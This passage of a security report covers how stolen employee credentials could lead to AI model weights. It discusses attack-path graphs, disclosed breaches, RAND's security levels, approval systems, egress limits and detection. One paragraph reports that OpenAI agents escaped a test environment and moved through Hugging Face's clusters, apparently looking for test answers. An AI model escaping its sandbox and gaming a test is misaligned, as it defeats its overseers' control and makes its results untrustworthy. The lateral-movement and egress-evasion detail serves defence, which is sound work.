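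RAND warns that such tools may show people information they aren't authorized to see. This can happen when the tool reads everything through a service account with broad access and answers whoever asks. The tool should instead search only what the person asking is allowed to read. Researchers would lose no access they were entitled to, though this restriction may take some work to build. Even with it, the tool will find every sensitive message in an open channel, which makes careless channel settings more dangerous.

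### Separate spaces for the most sensitive projects

For a few projects, the developer can set up a separate chat system with its own member list, no connected applications, and access only from managed devices. It should require a fresh login with a security key. Otherwise, a thief with the identity provider's session token could use single sign-on to enter the protected chat as well as the ordinary one.

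This gives the strongest protection but causes the most trouble. Researchers have to watch two systems, and they can't easily ask an outside colleague for help without revealing the project. Managers and administrators tend to collect access to every space, so their accounts are the best to steal. I would keep such spaces for work that would save a rival many months, and move a project back into ordinary chat once its methods are public.

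Before choosing among these measures, a developer can test its exposure by giving a tester an ordinary new employee's account for one afternoon. The tester should look for working keys, the names of the checkpoint storage systems, the people who approve access to them, and a usable description of an unreleased training method. The search should use both the chat application's search and the company's AI tools, because an AI tool's first answer may reveal a channel that nobody would find by browsing.

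## Tracing how far a researcher's account reaches toward the weights

A thief with a researcher's chat login may learn where the checkpoints are but not be able to open them. The thief then has to find another credential that gets closer, use it, and search again. Security staff call this spread from the first system to others lateral movement. A company can predict the routes an intruder might take by mapping which accounts, machines, jobs and files give control of which others.

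### Drawing the graph

The map is a graph in which each account, machine, job, credential and storage area is a point, and arrows join the points. An arrow runs from A to B if someone who controls A can control or read B. For example, a researcher's account has an arrow to the cluster's login machine, and that machine has an arrow to every key saved on it. If one of the keys opens a storage area, an arrow runs from that key to the storage area.

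*Practical Graph Optimisation and AI-Driven Models for Active Directory Security Hardening* (2026) traces the "identity snowball attack" to a 2009 paper by Dunagan, Zheng and Simon. In this attack, an intruder starts with one user's account and uses it to get others. Tools such as BloodHound now graph these attack paths using data from Active Directory, Microsoft's directory of a company's accounts and computers. They usually search for paths to the accounts that control the whole directory. An AI developer should add its checkpoint storage as a target, because a service account may be able to read every checkpoint without any control over the directory.

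Cloud permissions fit the same scheme. *Scalable Privilege Analysis for Multi-Cloud Big Data Platforms* (2025) gives the example of Alice, whose developer role can read a certain storage area. *CloudLens* (2024) writes each permission as a three-part statement of an identity, an action, and the account or data store the action applies to. It adds a four-part statement for identities that can create new permissions. These identities are easy to overlook because the storage's own access list doesn't show that they can grant access. For example, an administrator of a user group may have no access to checkpoints today but be able to give the group access within a minute.

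*TAC* (2023) sorts the ways of gaining extra cloud permissions into five categories. Its software applies 219 templates for how one permission can lead to another, repeatedly until it finds nothing new. The paper describes a real theft of more than 100 million customer records, in which the intruder began with an overly permissive role on one cloud machine and used it to take on a second role that could read the storage.

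A security team can search for paths to its own checkpoints like this:

1. Mark every place that holds a usable copy of the weights.
2. Export the permissions from the identity provider, cloud, cluster, code host, build system and secret store, and turn them into arrows.
3. Start at the marked places and find every point with an arrow into them. Then find every point with an arrow into those, and continue until no new points appear.
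4. Count the employees' accounts among the points found. A thief with any of these could have a path to the weights.
5. Try the shortest paths with a test account, since some of the arrows will be wrong.

A computer can do the search easily because it needs to follow each arrow only once. Steps 1 and 2 take most of the work. Copies of checkpoints pile up in evaluation folders, backups and half-finished experiments, and RAND warns that a less secure copy gives a thief a separate path even if the main storage is well protected.

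Searching for whole paths also changes which problems look urgent. *Thinking in Graphs* (2026) describes a public storage area that leaks a settings file containing an old key. The key opens a test account that has permission to read production secrets. A reviewer who saw these faults in four separate reports might rank each as minor, but together they let a stranger on the internet reach the company's most sensitive data. The paper suggests where to break such chains using betweenness, which counts how many of the shortest paths run through each point.

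A graph built only from permissions will miss paths that depend on a software flaw. To allow for this, the team can assume that an intruder already controls an exposed server, such as a help forum, and run the search again from there. The team should also label arrows that require another person's approval, since a thief can't follow them alone.

### Why research systems have so many arrows

A payroll system does much the same things every month, so an administrator can list the access each account needs. Researchers write new programs every day and often can't say in advance which files they will need, so companies tend to give them broad access. Some common research tools extend that access further.

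Teams sometimes share one account on the cluster so that anybody can restart a colleague's job at night. Anyone who steals a member's login can then use the shared account, and the logs won't show whose login it was. Programs can share credentials too. In its report on a July 2026 incident, OpenAI disclosed that many of its research workloads shared one credential by design, and that misuse of it led to administrator access to a shared internal service.

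Notebooks are another common route. A notebook server runs whatever code the user types, usually on a machine inside the cluster and with that machine's permissions. Stealing a notebook's session token is much more serious than stealing one for an ordinary web page, because the thief can run programs with it.

Job schedulers, which decide what runs on which machines, create a path that is harder to see. A researcher writes the code for a job, but the job runs under a service account. Her code can read whatever that account can read, including files she can't open herself. A reviewer who checks only the researcher's own permissions will conclude that she has no access to the checkpoints.

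Service accounts often have wide access for good reasons. An evaluation team has to test each new checkpoint, and a fine-tuning team (which trains a finished model further for a particular use) needs one to start from. New checkpoints may appear every few hours, so it's easiest to let both teams read the entire storage area. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed about how many people should have access to weights. Some insisted weights can't be secure unless the number falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified.

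Experiment trackers record the settings and results of training runs. If a job's settings include a storage key, the tracker may save the key where the whole research department can read it. Even without storage keys, a tracker can be valuable to a thief, as the leaked Weights & Biases keys showed.

An intruder can also use model files to get from one account to another, because loading a shared model may run code that came with it. Siddiq (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting*, examined five model-sharing platforms and found widespread reliance on unsafe default settings and persistent confusion among developers about the risk. Formats meant to contain only data aren't always safe either. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) reports six previously unknown flaws in machine-learning tools, each of which let a model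 file run an attacker's code.

These findings reveal routes between accounts that a list of read permissions would omit. If one researcher can write to a shared model folder and a colleague's jobs load models from it, someone who steals the first researcher's account may be able to control the colleague's jobs. Write access to a widely used folder can therefore matter more than read access to a sensitive one.

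Hugging Face had an intrusion of roughly this kind in July 2026. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that a malicious dataset ran code on one of the company's data-processing machines. The intruders collected cloud and cluster credentials from there and moved into several internal clusters over a weekend. According to Fortune (2026), they were OpenAI's AI agents, which had escaped a test environment and were apparently looking for the answers to a test. Hugging Face found unauthorized access to some internal datasets but no sign of tampering with its public models. The agents got in through a software flaw, but they needed credentials to move from one machine to the clusters.

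### A worked example

Suppose an AI developer has 1,000 staff, of whom 50 can read checkpoints from their own accounts. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) A thief who steals one account at random has a 5% chance of direct access to the weights. A thief who steals ten has a chance of

1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 40%.

The company then sets up one shared service account to run evaluation jobs. It can read every checkpoint, and 300 people, including the original 50, may submit jobs under it. The storage's access list grows by a single entry, from 50 to 51. But a random stolen account now has a 30% chance of leading to the weights, and ten accounts have a chance of

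1 − 0.7^10 ≈ 97%.

| Accounts stolen at random | 50 people can reach the weights | 300 people can reach the weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 30% |
| 2 | 10% | 51% |
| 10 | 40% | 97% |

A thief needs two random accounts for a better than even chance with the service account in place, and would need 14 without it.

The calculation assumes that a stolen credential lets the thief do everything the employee can, but often it doesn't. A chat token, for example, can't submit a job. If one theft in three yielded a credential that could submit jobs, each theft would have a 10% chance of leading to the weights, and ten thefts would have a 65% chance. That is still much higher than the 40% chance before the company created the service account, and the 40% would also be lower if some of those thefts yielded only chat tokens.

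Thefts may also be far from random. A poisoned software package, like the TanStack ones, infects the computers of people who install it. If it's a machine-learning package, its victims will include an unusually large share of the people who work with checkpoints, and several of them may install it on the same day.

Deliberate targeting raises the risk further. Suppose an attacker emails 50 employees and each has a 2% chance of falling for it, as in the earlier phishing example. If only 50 people, or 5% of the company, can read checkpoints and the attacker picks targets at random, each email has a 0.1% chance of success (2% of 5%), and the chance of getting at least one useful account is about 5%. If the attacker instead emails exactly the 50 people who can read checkpoints, that chance rises to 64%, about 13 times as high for the same number of emails. A stolen chat account can help the attacker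 find out who those people are.

The company can give those 50 people better devices and security keys. If this cuts each person's risk from 2% to 0.2%, the targeted attack has only about a 10% chance of success. But this fails if there is a shared service account, because the attacker can email 50 of the other 250 people who are allowed to use the account. They have only ordinary protection, so the chance returns to 64%. A developer therefore has to find out who can reach the weights indirectly before deciding whom to protect.

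### Fireworks AI, October 2026

Fireworks AI runs open AI models for more than 10,000 business customers and lets them train their own versions. Its systems hold customers' models, datasets and keys, although it isn't a typical AI developer.

On October 6, 2026, Fireworks AI discovered that somebody was using its internal credentials without permission. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) reports that the intruder had reached the settings of evaluation jobs in a limited number of customers' accounts, including API keys and tokens that the customers had stored as secrets. Fireworks said at the time that it had no evidence of access to customers' models, datasets, training data or traffic.

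Later that month, the intruder used a different route. Fireworks rented research and development machines from an outside cloud provider, which had its own security incident on October 23. The next day the intruder went through the provider to reach Fireworks' development machines and ran a program there, which exposed more customer data. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who said tens of thousands of files were involved, some containing customer data.

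On November 9, Fireworks published a much worse assessment of the early October breach. Its investigation had found that the intruder affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts (quoted in Claims Journal). "Incomplete" could mean that the intruder got only some of a finished model's files, or that the models were still in training. 杨 (2026), in *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*, takes it to mean unfinished weights. The difference matters because half the files of a finished model may be useless, while a checkpoint from late in training could work nearly as well as the final version. Nobody has said publicly whose models they were or how good they were.

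The damage spread beyond Fireworks through its customers' keys. Uber says an attacker used Fireworks' valid credentials on October 7 to read driver's licence data from storage Uber had built for Fireworks, and that Uber's alerts never went off. *Hackers stole data on thousands of Uber drivers* (Bureau of AI, 2026) cites state notices showing that the theft affected at least 7,870 people. The coding company Cursor says a key it had issued to Fireworks gave access to stored records from Cursor's coding agents. Those records contained further credentials, which led to a tampered extension for Claude Code that Cursor's marketplace served for about 11 hours.

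*Notion Customer Data Compromised in Fireworks AI Hack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that intruders also accessed AI chat transcripts from fewer than 1% of customer workspaces at Notion, a workplace software company. Most of the transcripts couldn't be linked to a particular customer. David cautions that no public statement confirms that one intrusion caused all three companies' data losses, although each company points to Fireworks.

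Fireworks hasn't said how the intruder got its internal credentials. In *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, Greig (2026) reports that investigators blamed a well-known criminal group that wants money. Fireworks connected the breaches to "LLMjacking", in which thieves steal access to AI models and resell it. Google's investigators have seen this run up charges of more than $100,000 in a day. Such a group wants working keys, so it may have come across the weights by chance.

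A graph of Fireworks' own accounts would have missed the paths that ran into the company from its cloud provider and out to its customers. An AI developer that sends checkpoints to an outside company for testing or hosting should include that company's staff and machines in the graph, or at least treat the company as a single point that an intruder might control. The same applies to software suppliers. SiliconANGLE's *Developer tooling provider Vercel discloses breach that exposed some users' data* (2026) reports that a breach at Vercel, which hosts web applications, began with an outside AI tool called Context.ai.

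### 1Password, November 2026

1Password makes a password manager, so its customers' encrypted vaults are about as attractive to thieves as an AI developer's weights. On November 19, 2026, it began investigating an intruder who had got into an employee's company GitHub account. The Hacker News' *1Password Hacked, Customer Data and Source Code Stolen in GitHub Account Breach* (2026) mentions a stolen token but doesn't explain how the intruder obtained it.

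The intruder copied source code from private repositories and gained access to the build system. From there, the intruder pushed malicious code to 1Password's backend machines to download data on some customers, including names, email addresses and account details. *1Password Breach Exposes Customer Data, Internal Source Code* (Kovacs, 2026) gives the same sequence. The intruder therefore reached production systems from a single employee's code account, even though that employee presumably had no need to read customer records.

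The vaults stayed closed because 1Password encrypts each one with keys that only the customer has. Neither the company nor an intruder on its servers can read them, so the graph has no arrow from the servers to the vaults' contents. This encryption is a much stronger barrier than a permission setting, which an administrator, or someone using an administrator's account, could change.

An AI developer can't copy this completely. 1Password never needs to read a vault, but a serving machine has to use the weights to answer a question, so the keys must exist somewhere inside the company's systems. OpenAI's proposal to decrypt weights only inside the graphics processor would confine the keys to a much smaller part of those systems. An intruder who controlled the build system might still be able to change the program that runs on the processor, so a developer should check whether its build system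 has a path to the serving machines.

### Comparing the disclosed incidents

| Incident | Credential used | Farthest system reached | Weights taken? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's forum, early 2023 | Not disclosed | Internal messaging | No, according to two people familiar with the breach |
| Lasso's research, November 2023 | Hugging Face tokens left in public files | Private model repositories | Yes, one private Microsoft model, by a researcher |
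| Vercel, April 2026 | Access through an outside AI tool | Customer data | None reported |
| TanStack malware at OpenAI, May 2026 | Access of two employees with infected devices | Internal code repositories | None reported |
| Mistral, May 2026 | Not fully disclosed; traced to one developer's device | Code management system | None reported |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Cloud and cluster credentials from a data-processing machine | Several internal clusters | None reported |
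| Hacktron at OpenAI, July 2026 | Forum login tokens, then an employee's Codex account | Internal code repository | No |
| Fireworks AI, October 2026 | Internal credentials; later, access through a cloud provider | Customers' accounts and development machines | Intruder accessed incomplete weights |
| 1Password, November 2026 | Employee's GitHub account | Backend machines | No; customers' vaults not reached |

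Intruders reached model files in two of these cases, both times at a service that stores models for other companies. Lasso's researcher needed only one step, because the token gave access to the private model. At the AI developers that train their own large models, the known intrusions got no further than chat or code. This roughly fits a graph in which code is one or two arrows from an ordinary employee's account and checkpoints are several. This is weak evidence, though, because none of these companies has published its permissions, so an outsider can't tell how many more steps an intruder would have needed to reach the checkpoints.

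### Why no large developer has reported stolen weights

No large AI developer has publicly reported that an intruder used stolen credentials to take the weights of one of its main models. One encouraging explanation is that the barriers around weights have worked. OpenAI keeps its weights out of its main code repository, and Mistral said its research environment was untouched. Large models are also awkward to move. According to RAND, their size, which can reach terabytes, should make theft easier to notice or prevent. However, *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) found that a thief could shrink the files at least 16-fold.

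This explanation lacks direct support, because none of the public accounts describes an intruder who tried to open a large developer's checkpoint storage and failed. The Hacktron researchers stopped on purpose. OpenAI saw no misuse of the credentials that the TanStack malware took. Other intruders wanted something they could sell quickly. Evidence of a working barrier would look like Cloudflare's 2022 login records, which show attempts that failed at the security key.

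The discouraging explanation is that weights have been stolen and nobody noticed or disclosed it. Copying weights leaves the originals in place, and a government that wanted to use them would have no reason to demand a ransom. Uber's alerts failed to detect a thief who used valid credentials. Fireworks took a month to learn that its first statement was too optimistic. OpenAI's 2023 breach stayed secret for more than a year.

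The absence of public reports is stronger evidence that no thefts have happened if a theft would be likely to become public. If three thefts had taken place and each had a 20% chance of becoming public (both numbers are invented), the chance of hearing about none of them would be 0.8^3, or about 51%, so the absence of reports would be almost no evidence against them. If each had a 90% chance of becoming public, the chance of hearing about none of them would be only 0.1%.

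Criminals who steal data for money usually advertise it, as TeamPCP did with Mistral's code. No one is known to have advertised a leading model's weights, which is fairly good evidence that such groups haven't taken any. It is poor evidence about whether states have, because experts RAND interviewed said that states' best-resourced attacks mostly stay hidden.

Developers could produce better evidence by trying to steal their own weights. RAND's fourth security level calls for automated and manual attempts. A tester could start with an ordinary researcher's account, follow the shortest paths in the graph and record how far each attempt got. The developer could keep the paths secret but publish the number of attempts and how many reached a checkpoint.

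## Putting barriers between a valid login and the weights

Suppose a thief has gotten past the security keys and device checks and is signed in as a researcher who works with checkpoints. What the thief can do with the checkpoint files then depends on the controls between the researcher's account and those files.

### Least privilege and temporary access

Under least privilege, a program that evaluates one checkpoint can read that checkpoint and no others. At the lowest of its five security levels, RAND accepts "a small number of predefined roles", such as engineering and human resources. These roles are too broad for an AI developer, because an engineering role could include hundreds of people who never open a checkpoint. At the second level, the security team must track what each person, device and program can reach, and frequently remove unneeded access.

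Least privilege limits the damage from any kind of stolen credential, since the thief gets only the victim's permissions. It fails when permissions accumulate as people change projects, or when many programs share one credential, as OpenAI's research workloads did before its July 2026 incident. The drawback is that researchers have to ask for access when they need a file nobody expected them to use.

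Temporary access goes further by keeping the permission switched off until somebody requests it, and switching it off again a few hours later. In a hypothetical team of 50 people who work with checkpoints, each needs access for two four-hour periods a week. Each person has access for 8 of the week's 168 hours, or about 5% of the time, so on average two or three accounts can open the checkpoints at any moment, instead of 50.

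If researchers have only temporary access to the weights, a thief who copies a session token at a random moment will probably find that access switched off. But a thief who controls a researcher's laptop can wait a few days for her to switch it on, or request it in her name. Temporary access also does little to protect service accounts, because a training job that runs for weeks needs access the whole time.

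### Two-party authorization

Two-party authorization means that a second person must approve a request for access. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the company's version, in which an employee who needs access to weights must sign in with a physical security key, give a reason, and get another person's approval at the time of the request. The permission then expires automatically.

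This can stop a thief who has one person's password, session token or even laptop. RAND would also require a security key for every sensitive action, or at least for any action taken more than about 60 seconds after the key was last used. A copied session token would then be nearly useless for reaching the weights, even while the victim's access was switched on.

The protection depends heavily on who may approve. In the earlier phishing example, an attacker had a 64% chance of getting at least one of 50 accounts, each with an invented 2% risk. If any of the 50 can approve any other's request, the attacker needs two accounts, and the chance of getting them is

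1 − 0.98^50 − 50 × 0.02 × 0.98^49 ≈ 26%.

If only five of the 50 may approve requests, and the other 45 may only make them, the attacker needs one account from each group. The chance falls to

(1 − 0.98^45) × (1 − 0.98^5) ≈ 6%.

The company can also give those five approvers its strictest protection. Both calculations assume the thefts are independent. That is doubtful, because the TanStack malware ran on two OpenAI employees' devices at once.

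The thief may not need a second account if the approver agrees to everything. An approver who gets 30 requests a day will stop reading them, and a thief using a real researcher's account can copy the wording of her old requests. Each request should name a specific job that the approver can look up. If anything looks odd, the approver should phone the researcher, because the thief may also control her chat account.

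An intruder may also be able to bypass the approval system. RAND's examples are using a "force submit" feature and opening files directly instead of through the standard tools. An administrator who can rewrite the approval rules can also get around them, so changes to those rules need two people too. At its fourth level, RAND adds a wait of at least 24 hours before changes to the code that controls access to the weights take effect. Otherwise an intruder with several employees' devices could propose a harmful change and approve it overnight.

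The approvals take little time. If the 50 people each make two requests a week, and each request takes seven minutes of the two employees' combined time (again invented), the company loses about 12 hours of work a week. Delays are a bigger nuisance. A researcher whose job fails at 3 a.m. needs an approver who is awake, and a 24-hour wait could hold up an urgent repair.

### Separate machines for privileged work

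A hardened workstation is a computer that an employee uses only for sensitive work. It has no email, ordinary web browsing or freely installed packages, so most of the infostealers and fake login pages described earlier never reach it. If the systems that hold weights accept connections only from these machines, a session token stolen from an employee's everyday laptop won't give access to them.

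RAND suggests using machines as restricted as a Chromebook. It adds that a computer that does very little is easier to monitor because unusual behaviour stands out. Anthropic has adopted part of this approach by letting only approved programs run on its devices. It says this, together with its monitoring software, blocks "less sophisticated malware".

A list of approved programs leaves a gap at an AI developer because researchers need Python, and once Python is approved, it may run a poisoned package that isn't on the list. RAND thinks that popular machine-learning platforms would probably fail a strict review because they depend on so much outside code, and that securing or replacing them would take a very significant effort. Researchers would also have to carry a second machine and work on it without their usual tools. A company can reasonably start with administrators and the people who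 approve access, since they need few research tools.

### Using a model without reading its files

Most people who work with a model need its answers or measurements, not a copy of its weights. A company can therefore let them use the model through software that never releases the weight files. A thief who stole one of their logins could misuse the model while the login worked, but would not get a copy of the weights.

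RAND requires this from its third level up and describes three ways to do it:

- **Reviewed functions.** Users send text and get text back. Trusted researchers get extra functions for fine-tuning, which pass numbers through the model and return the results.
- **A limited output.** Researchers run any code they like on a secure server, but the server returns very little data. RAND's example is 400 kilobytes an hour, which adds up to about 3.5 gigabytes a year, or 0.35% of a one-terabyte model.
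- **An isolated room.** Researchers work freely with the weights on machines that have no outside connection, and nobody may carry electronic storage in or out.

The first method can fail in ways a reviewer might miss. A program can extract every weight in the model by repeatedly calling a harmless-looking function that returns one weight by its position. Letting researchers choose the formula for measuring the model's errors during training can also leak the weights.

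These barriers would disrupt some people's work more than others'. Somebody who tests a model's answers may hardly notice the change. But popular software for debugging and for interpretability research (the study of what happens inside a model) reads the weights directly, and RAND notes that this software satisfies none of the three options. Its users would have to work in the isolated room, accept a tight limit on output, or wait for somebody to write new tools.

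### Encrypting the weights

Encryption protects the weights from a thief who can copy the files but can't get the key. The difficult part is giving the key to the machines that run the model without giving it to anyone who signs in to them. A system can do this as follows:

1. The storage holds only encrypted weights.
2. When a serving machine starts, its hardware produces a signed statement of exactly which software is running.
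3. A key service compares the statement with a list of approved machines and software.
4. If they match, the service sends the key to a protected part of the machine's processor.
5. The weights are decrypted only there, and only the model's answers come out.

The protected part is called a trusted execution environment, and the general method is called confidential computing. Someone with a stolen storage key, like the one in Microsoft's leaked link, would get only unreadable files. An intruder with administrator access to the serving machine wouldn't get the weights either.

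Someone who can add software to the approved list can still defeat the system. RAND noted in 2024 that existing versions for graphics processors didn't protect against physical attacks. It also wants the environment to create the key itself, never release it, and run only audited code that can't output the weights.

The experts RAND interviewed agreed overwhelmingly that confidential computing was an important next step, although it wasn't ready for production in mid-2024. It also makes debugging harder, because engineers can't look inside the protected memory. In February 2026, Anthropic listed a study of confidential computing throughout research as a possible project. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) reports that the two projects it chose in April were a small mock-up of a highly secure research environment and a way to prove which weights had produced an answer.

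### Limiting how fast data can leave

An egress limit caps how much data can leave a network, or how fast. Because the weights are so large, a cap that leaves plenty of room for text can make copying a whole model very slow. The time needed is the file size in bits divided by the connection speed.

Copying one terabyte at 1 gigabit per second takes about 2.2 hours, so a thief who starts at midnight can finish before most employees wake up. At 10 megabits per second, it takes about 9.3 days. The limit works no matter which credential the thief has stolen, unless that credential lets them change it. RAND therefore wants the fourth level's limit built into the hardware, for example with cables that can carry only so much data.

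Those 9.3 days help only if somebody notices the copying and stops it. The theft could also take less time, because the thief may not need every bit of the file. If the model stores each weight in 16 bits, the thief can round each one to 4 bits, and the smaller copy may still work well. The 16-fold compression described earlier would make the copy smaller still. RAND's suggested cap at the fourth level is far stricter than 10 megabits per second. It limits the data leaving each year to about 5% of the size of the weights, an average of about 13 kilobits per second for this model.

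| What the thief copies | At 1 gigabit per second | At 10 megabits per second | At 5% of the original size per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model, 1 terabyte | 2.2 hours | 9.3 days | 20 years |
| 4 bits per weight, 250 gigabytes | 33 minutes | 2.3 days | 5 years |
| 16-fold compression, 62.5 gigabytes | 8 minutes | 14 hours | 15 months |

RAND also warns that part of a model, perhaps a quarter of the weights, might provide dangerous capabilities. It therefore advises setting the limit as if the weights were at least ten times smaller than they are.

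A thief can also weaken a limit by splitting the data. If the cap of 10 megabits per second applies to each account separately, a thief with 20 accounts can copy the full terabyte in about 11 hours. The company therefore has to cap the total across accounts. It also has to add up traffic over months, because a patient thief may send a little each day to avoid attention.

RAND's example of a monthly allowance would let each approved researcher take out 1 gigabyte a month, for at most 50 accounts. A thief with one account would need about 21 years to copy the 250-gigabyte version. A thief with all 50 could copy it in five months, or copy the 62.5-gigabyte version in about five weeks.

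A developer has to send checkpoints to new data centres and backups, and an exception for these large transfers gives a thief a fast route out. RAND's third level requires several people, including a senior executive, to approve each full copy of the weights. The developer should also fix the destination in advance, so that a thief can't redirect an approved transfer.

The cap must also leave room for the model's answers. A busy serving site that sends out 4 megabytes of text per second (an invented figure) uses 32 megabits per second, more than three times the lower limit in the example. Such a site needs a higher cap and a way to check that its outgoing traffic consists of answers.

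The experts disagreed sharply about egress limits. Some told RAND that the limits were extremely useful and would barely affect legitimate work, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to it. They may have disagreed partly because they had different limits in mind. A cap of 10 megabits per second would annoy few people who only read text and charts, but a cap of 13 kilobits per second would rule out many ordinary ways of working.

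### RAND's five security levels

Each of RAND's levels, one for each class of attacker, includes everything required at the levels below it. These are the main changes in identity and access:

| Level | RAND's wording | Other requirements for identity and access |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Access is provided only to relevant subgroups of employees" | A second factor, usually a texted code or an app; no shared accounts |
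| 2 | "Multifactor authentication using FIDO authentication/hardware security keys" | Weights only on servers, never on laptops; a record of every sensitive action |
| 3 | "No one has persistent access" | Two people approve changes to sensitive code; interfaces that make copying difficult |
| 4 | "Hardware-enforced limits on output rate" | A 24-hour wait for changes to the access code; confidential computing; restricted devices |
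| 5 | "No one (including authorized personnel) can interact with the system alone" | No way to recover a lost key; at most 50 gigabytes a month leaves an isolated network |

The third level also caps the number of people with each kind of access. At most 100 people may run their own code with limited output, 50 may work directly with the weights on an isolated network, and 20 may make copies.

Experts largely agreed about the first two levels but disagreed deeply about the top two. RAND said in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve the fifth level. RAND offers the levels as a rough guide and warns that extra strength in one area doesn't make up for a gap in another.

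### What the developers say they do

Anthropic published its account in May 2025, when it first released a model under what it calls AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). The company described more than 100 new controls, including the two-party system and "preliminary" egress limits. To set those limits, it had to find out how data was leaving its systems, which it says also helped it detect intrusions.

ASL-3 is meant to stop criminals, corporate spies and untargeted attacks by state-sponsored groups. It excludes states that specifically target Anthropic, and about ten other groups with similar resources. It also excludes "sophisticated insiders", which Anthropic defines as people who have or can request access to systems that process weights. Before that month, according to Anthropic (2026), the policy had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders".

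So ASL-3 is meant to protect against a criminal who steals such a researcher's login, but not against the researcher herself, even though both would use the same account. ASL-3 therefore shouldn't be confused with RAND's third level, which has protection against insiders as a key goal.

Anthropic's later updates show slower progress on the strictest measures. In May 2026 it postponed the first phase of its mock-up by more than four months to focus on other security work, and doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. Anthropic (2026) reports that by October it had built prototype environments and was running workloads in them to measure the loss in productivity, but had not focused on the matching physical security. It planned to run some models in isolated environments soon, and to complete most of a broader list of security improvements by July 2027.

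Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) commits the company to keeping protections at least as strong as ASL-3. For more dangerous models, it recommends that the whole industry adopt security "roughly in line with RAND SL4", but Anthropic won't commit to doing so unilaterally. thezvi argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the earlier change from version 2.2 to version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, broke promises that many people had relied on.

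Besides the expiring access and multiple approvals described earlier, OpenAI's 2024 account of its research systems also covered network rules that let research machines connect only to approved internet addresses. These rules restrict where data can go, but not how much leaves. After the July 2026 Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's president, Brockman, wrote in *The Defender’s Window* that the company was investing in least privilege and network isolation, and using its models to find accounts with too much access. He said its systems should need "multiple independent controls to fail simultaneously" before a catastrophe could happen. He didn't say how many people can reach the weights or how fast data can leave.

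The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommends roughly the second of RAND's security levels for models that could greatly help with cyberattacks, and the third or fourth for models that could accelerate or automate AI research. Outsiders can't tell from a recommended level which controls the company has in place.

Anthropic holds several security certifications that required audits, including SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO 27001, and outside experts reviewed an early design of its ASL-3 controls and suggested important improvements. These checks have some value, but a certificate for a whole security programme doesn't show that the controls would stop a thief with a researcher's login from reaching the weights. Anthropic also admitted in 2025 that its controls had exceptions and bypasses, which it was working to reduce.

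The public can judge how well the approval systems and egress limits work only from the companies' own statements. Anthropic removes sensitive details from its public roadmap but gives the full version to all full-time employees, so many people could contradict a false claim about its plans. OpenAI has hired Hacktron to test its connections to outside services, which is different from testing access to the weights.

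### Do these controls slow research too much?

AI research involves many quick experiments, and a researcher who has to wait an hour for an approval may also lose her train of thought. A company that accepts these delays could fall behind one that doesn't. In its policy, Anthropic makes a similar argument about safety measures in general: if careful developers stop to put them in place while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace. The measures that reduce productivity the most were also the most controversial among RAND's experts.

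The best reply to the productivity objection is that most researchers don't need direct access to the weights. RAND argues that better interfaces can greatly reduce the conflict between security and productivity, because people who can use a model safely through an interface don't need its weights. Anthropic also says that its stricter reviews of code changes didn't significantly slow its engineers, partly because Claude helps with routine reviews. Working faster also benefits a developer less if its weights are stolen, because the thief gets the results of that work.

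The objection is much stronger against isolated networks and very low egress limits, particularly for interpretability research, which requires looking inside the model. Anthropic's prototype environments should provide measurements of how much these restrictions hinder research, and publishing the results would help other developers decide whether to adopt them. Developers can adopt temporary access, a small group of approvers and a cap on total outgoing data without waiting for those results, because these measures hinder most researchers very little.

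## Detecting an intruder who signs in with valid credentials

Approvals and egress limits slow a thief down, but the company still has to notice the theft in time to stop it. That is hard when the thief uses a researcher's login, because nothing malfunctions and the log looks the same as if she had signed in herself and opened a file she is allowed to open.

Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* describes intruders who stayed hidden for more than a year, often by using legitimate credentials instead of their own malware. They also used built-in tools, so their activity looked like an administrator's. Defenders therefore have to look for behaviour that is unusual for the account's owner, but most such behaviour has an innocent explanation.

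### Warning signs in the logs

The simplest alarm goes off when somebody signs in from a new device or place. But it also goes off when researchers travel or replace their laptops, and a thief can hide their location by renting a residential proxy, which routes traffic through an ordinary home's internet address, perhaps in the victim's own city. Microsoft's *Midnight Blizzard guidance for responders on nation state attack* (2024) describes a Russian state group that used so many of these addresses that lists of known bad ones were useless. These proxies can also reveal an intruder, because the address and location keep changing in ways that don't fit the real user.

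Defenders can also check where a session token is used. If it is active in London and 20 minutes later in Singapore, two parties probably have it. An honest employee can produce the same pattern by switching on a VPN, which sends her traffic through another city. A thief avoids the alarm by using a proxy near the victim or working through malware on the victim's laptop.

Adding a second factor is routine, but adding one and then opening systems the employee has never used is more suspicious. New employees do this in their first week, so the alarm has to account for the start date. Microsoft has a similar alert for applications, which triggers when an application's credentials change and its requests to the mail system rise sharply within a few days.

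Bulk reads are a useful sign of an intruder because a thief has to copy the data whichever credential they stole. But the alarm comes late, when data may already be leaving, and a patient thief can stay under any daily threshold. Read size is also a poor guide for model weights, since an evaluation job may load a whole checkpoint every morning. An alarm for a checkpoint going to a machine that has never loaded one would probably be more useful.

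### Canary tokens

A canary token is a fake credential or file whose only purpose is to raise an alarm when someone uses it. Nobody has a legitimate reason to use it, so false alarms should be rare. They do happen, for example when the company's own secret scanner tests whether the fake credential works.

Grafana Labs' *Grafana security update* (2025) reports that one of its thousands of canary tokens went off on Saturday, April 26, 2025. An automated GitHub process that Grafana had recently enabled had given an outsider access to a limited number of tokens. Grafana Labs says its security team then searched its records of code changes, logins, production access and the secret store. Grafana Labs' *Canary tokens* (2025) reports that by May 12 the team had concluded that the intruder hadn't changed any code or entered production systems.

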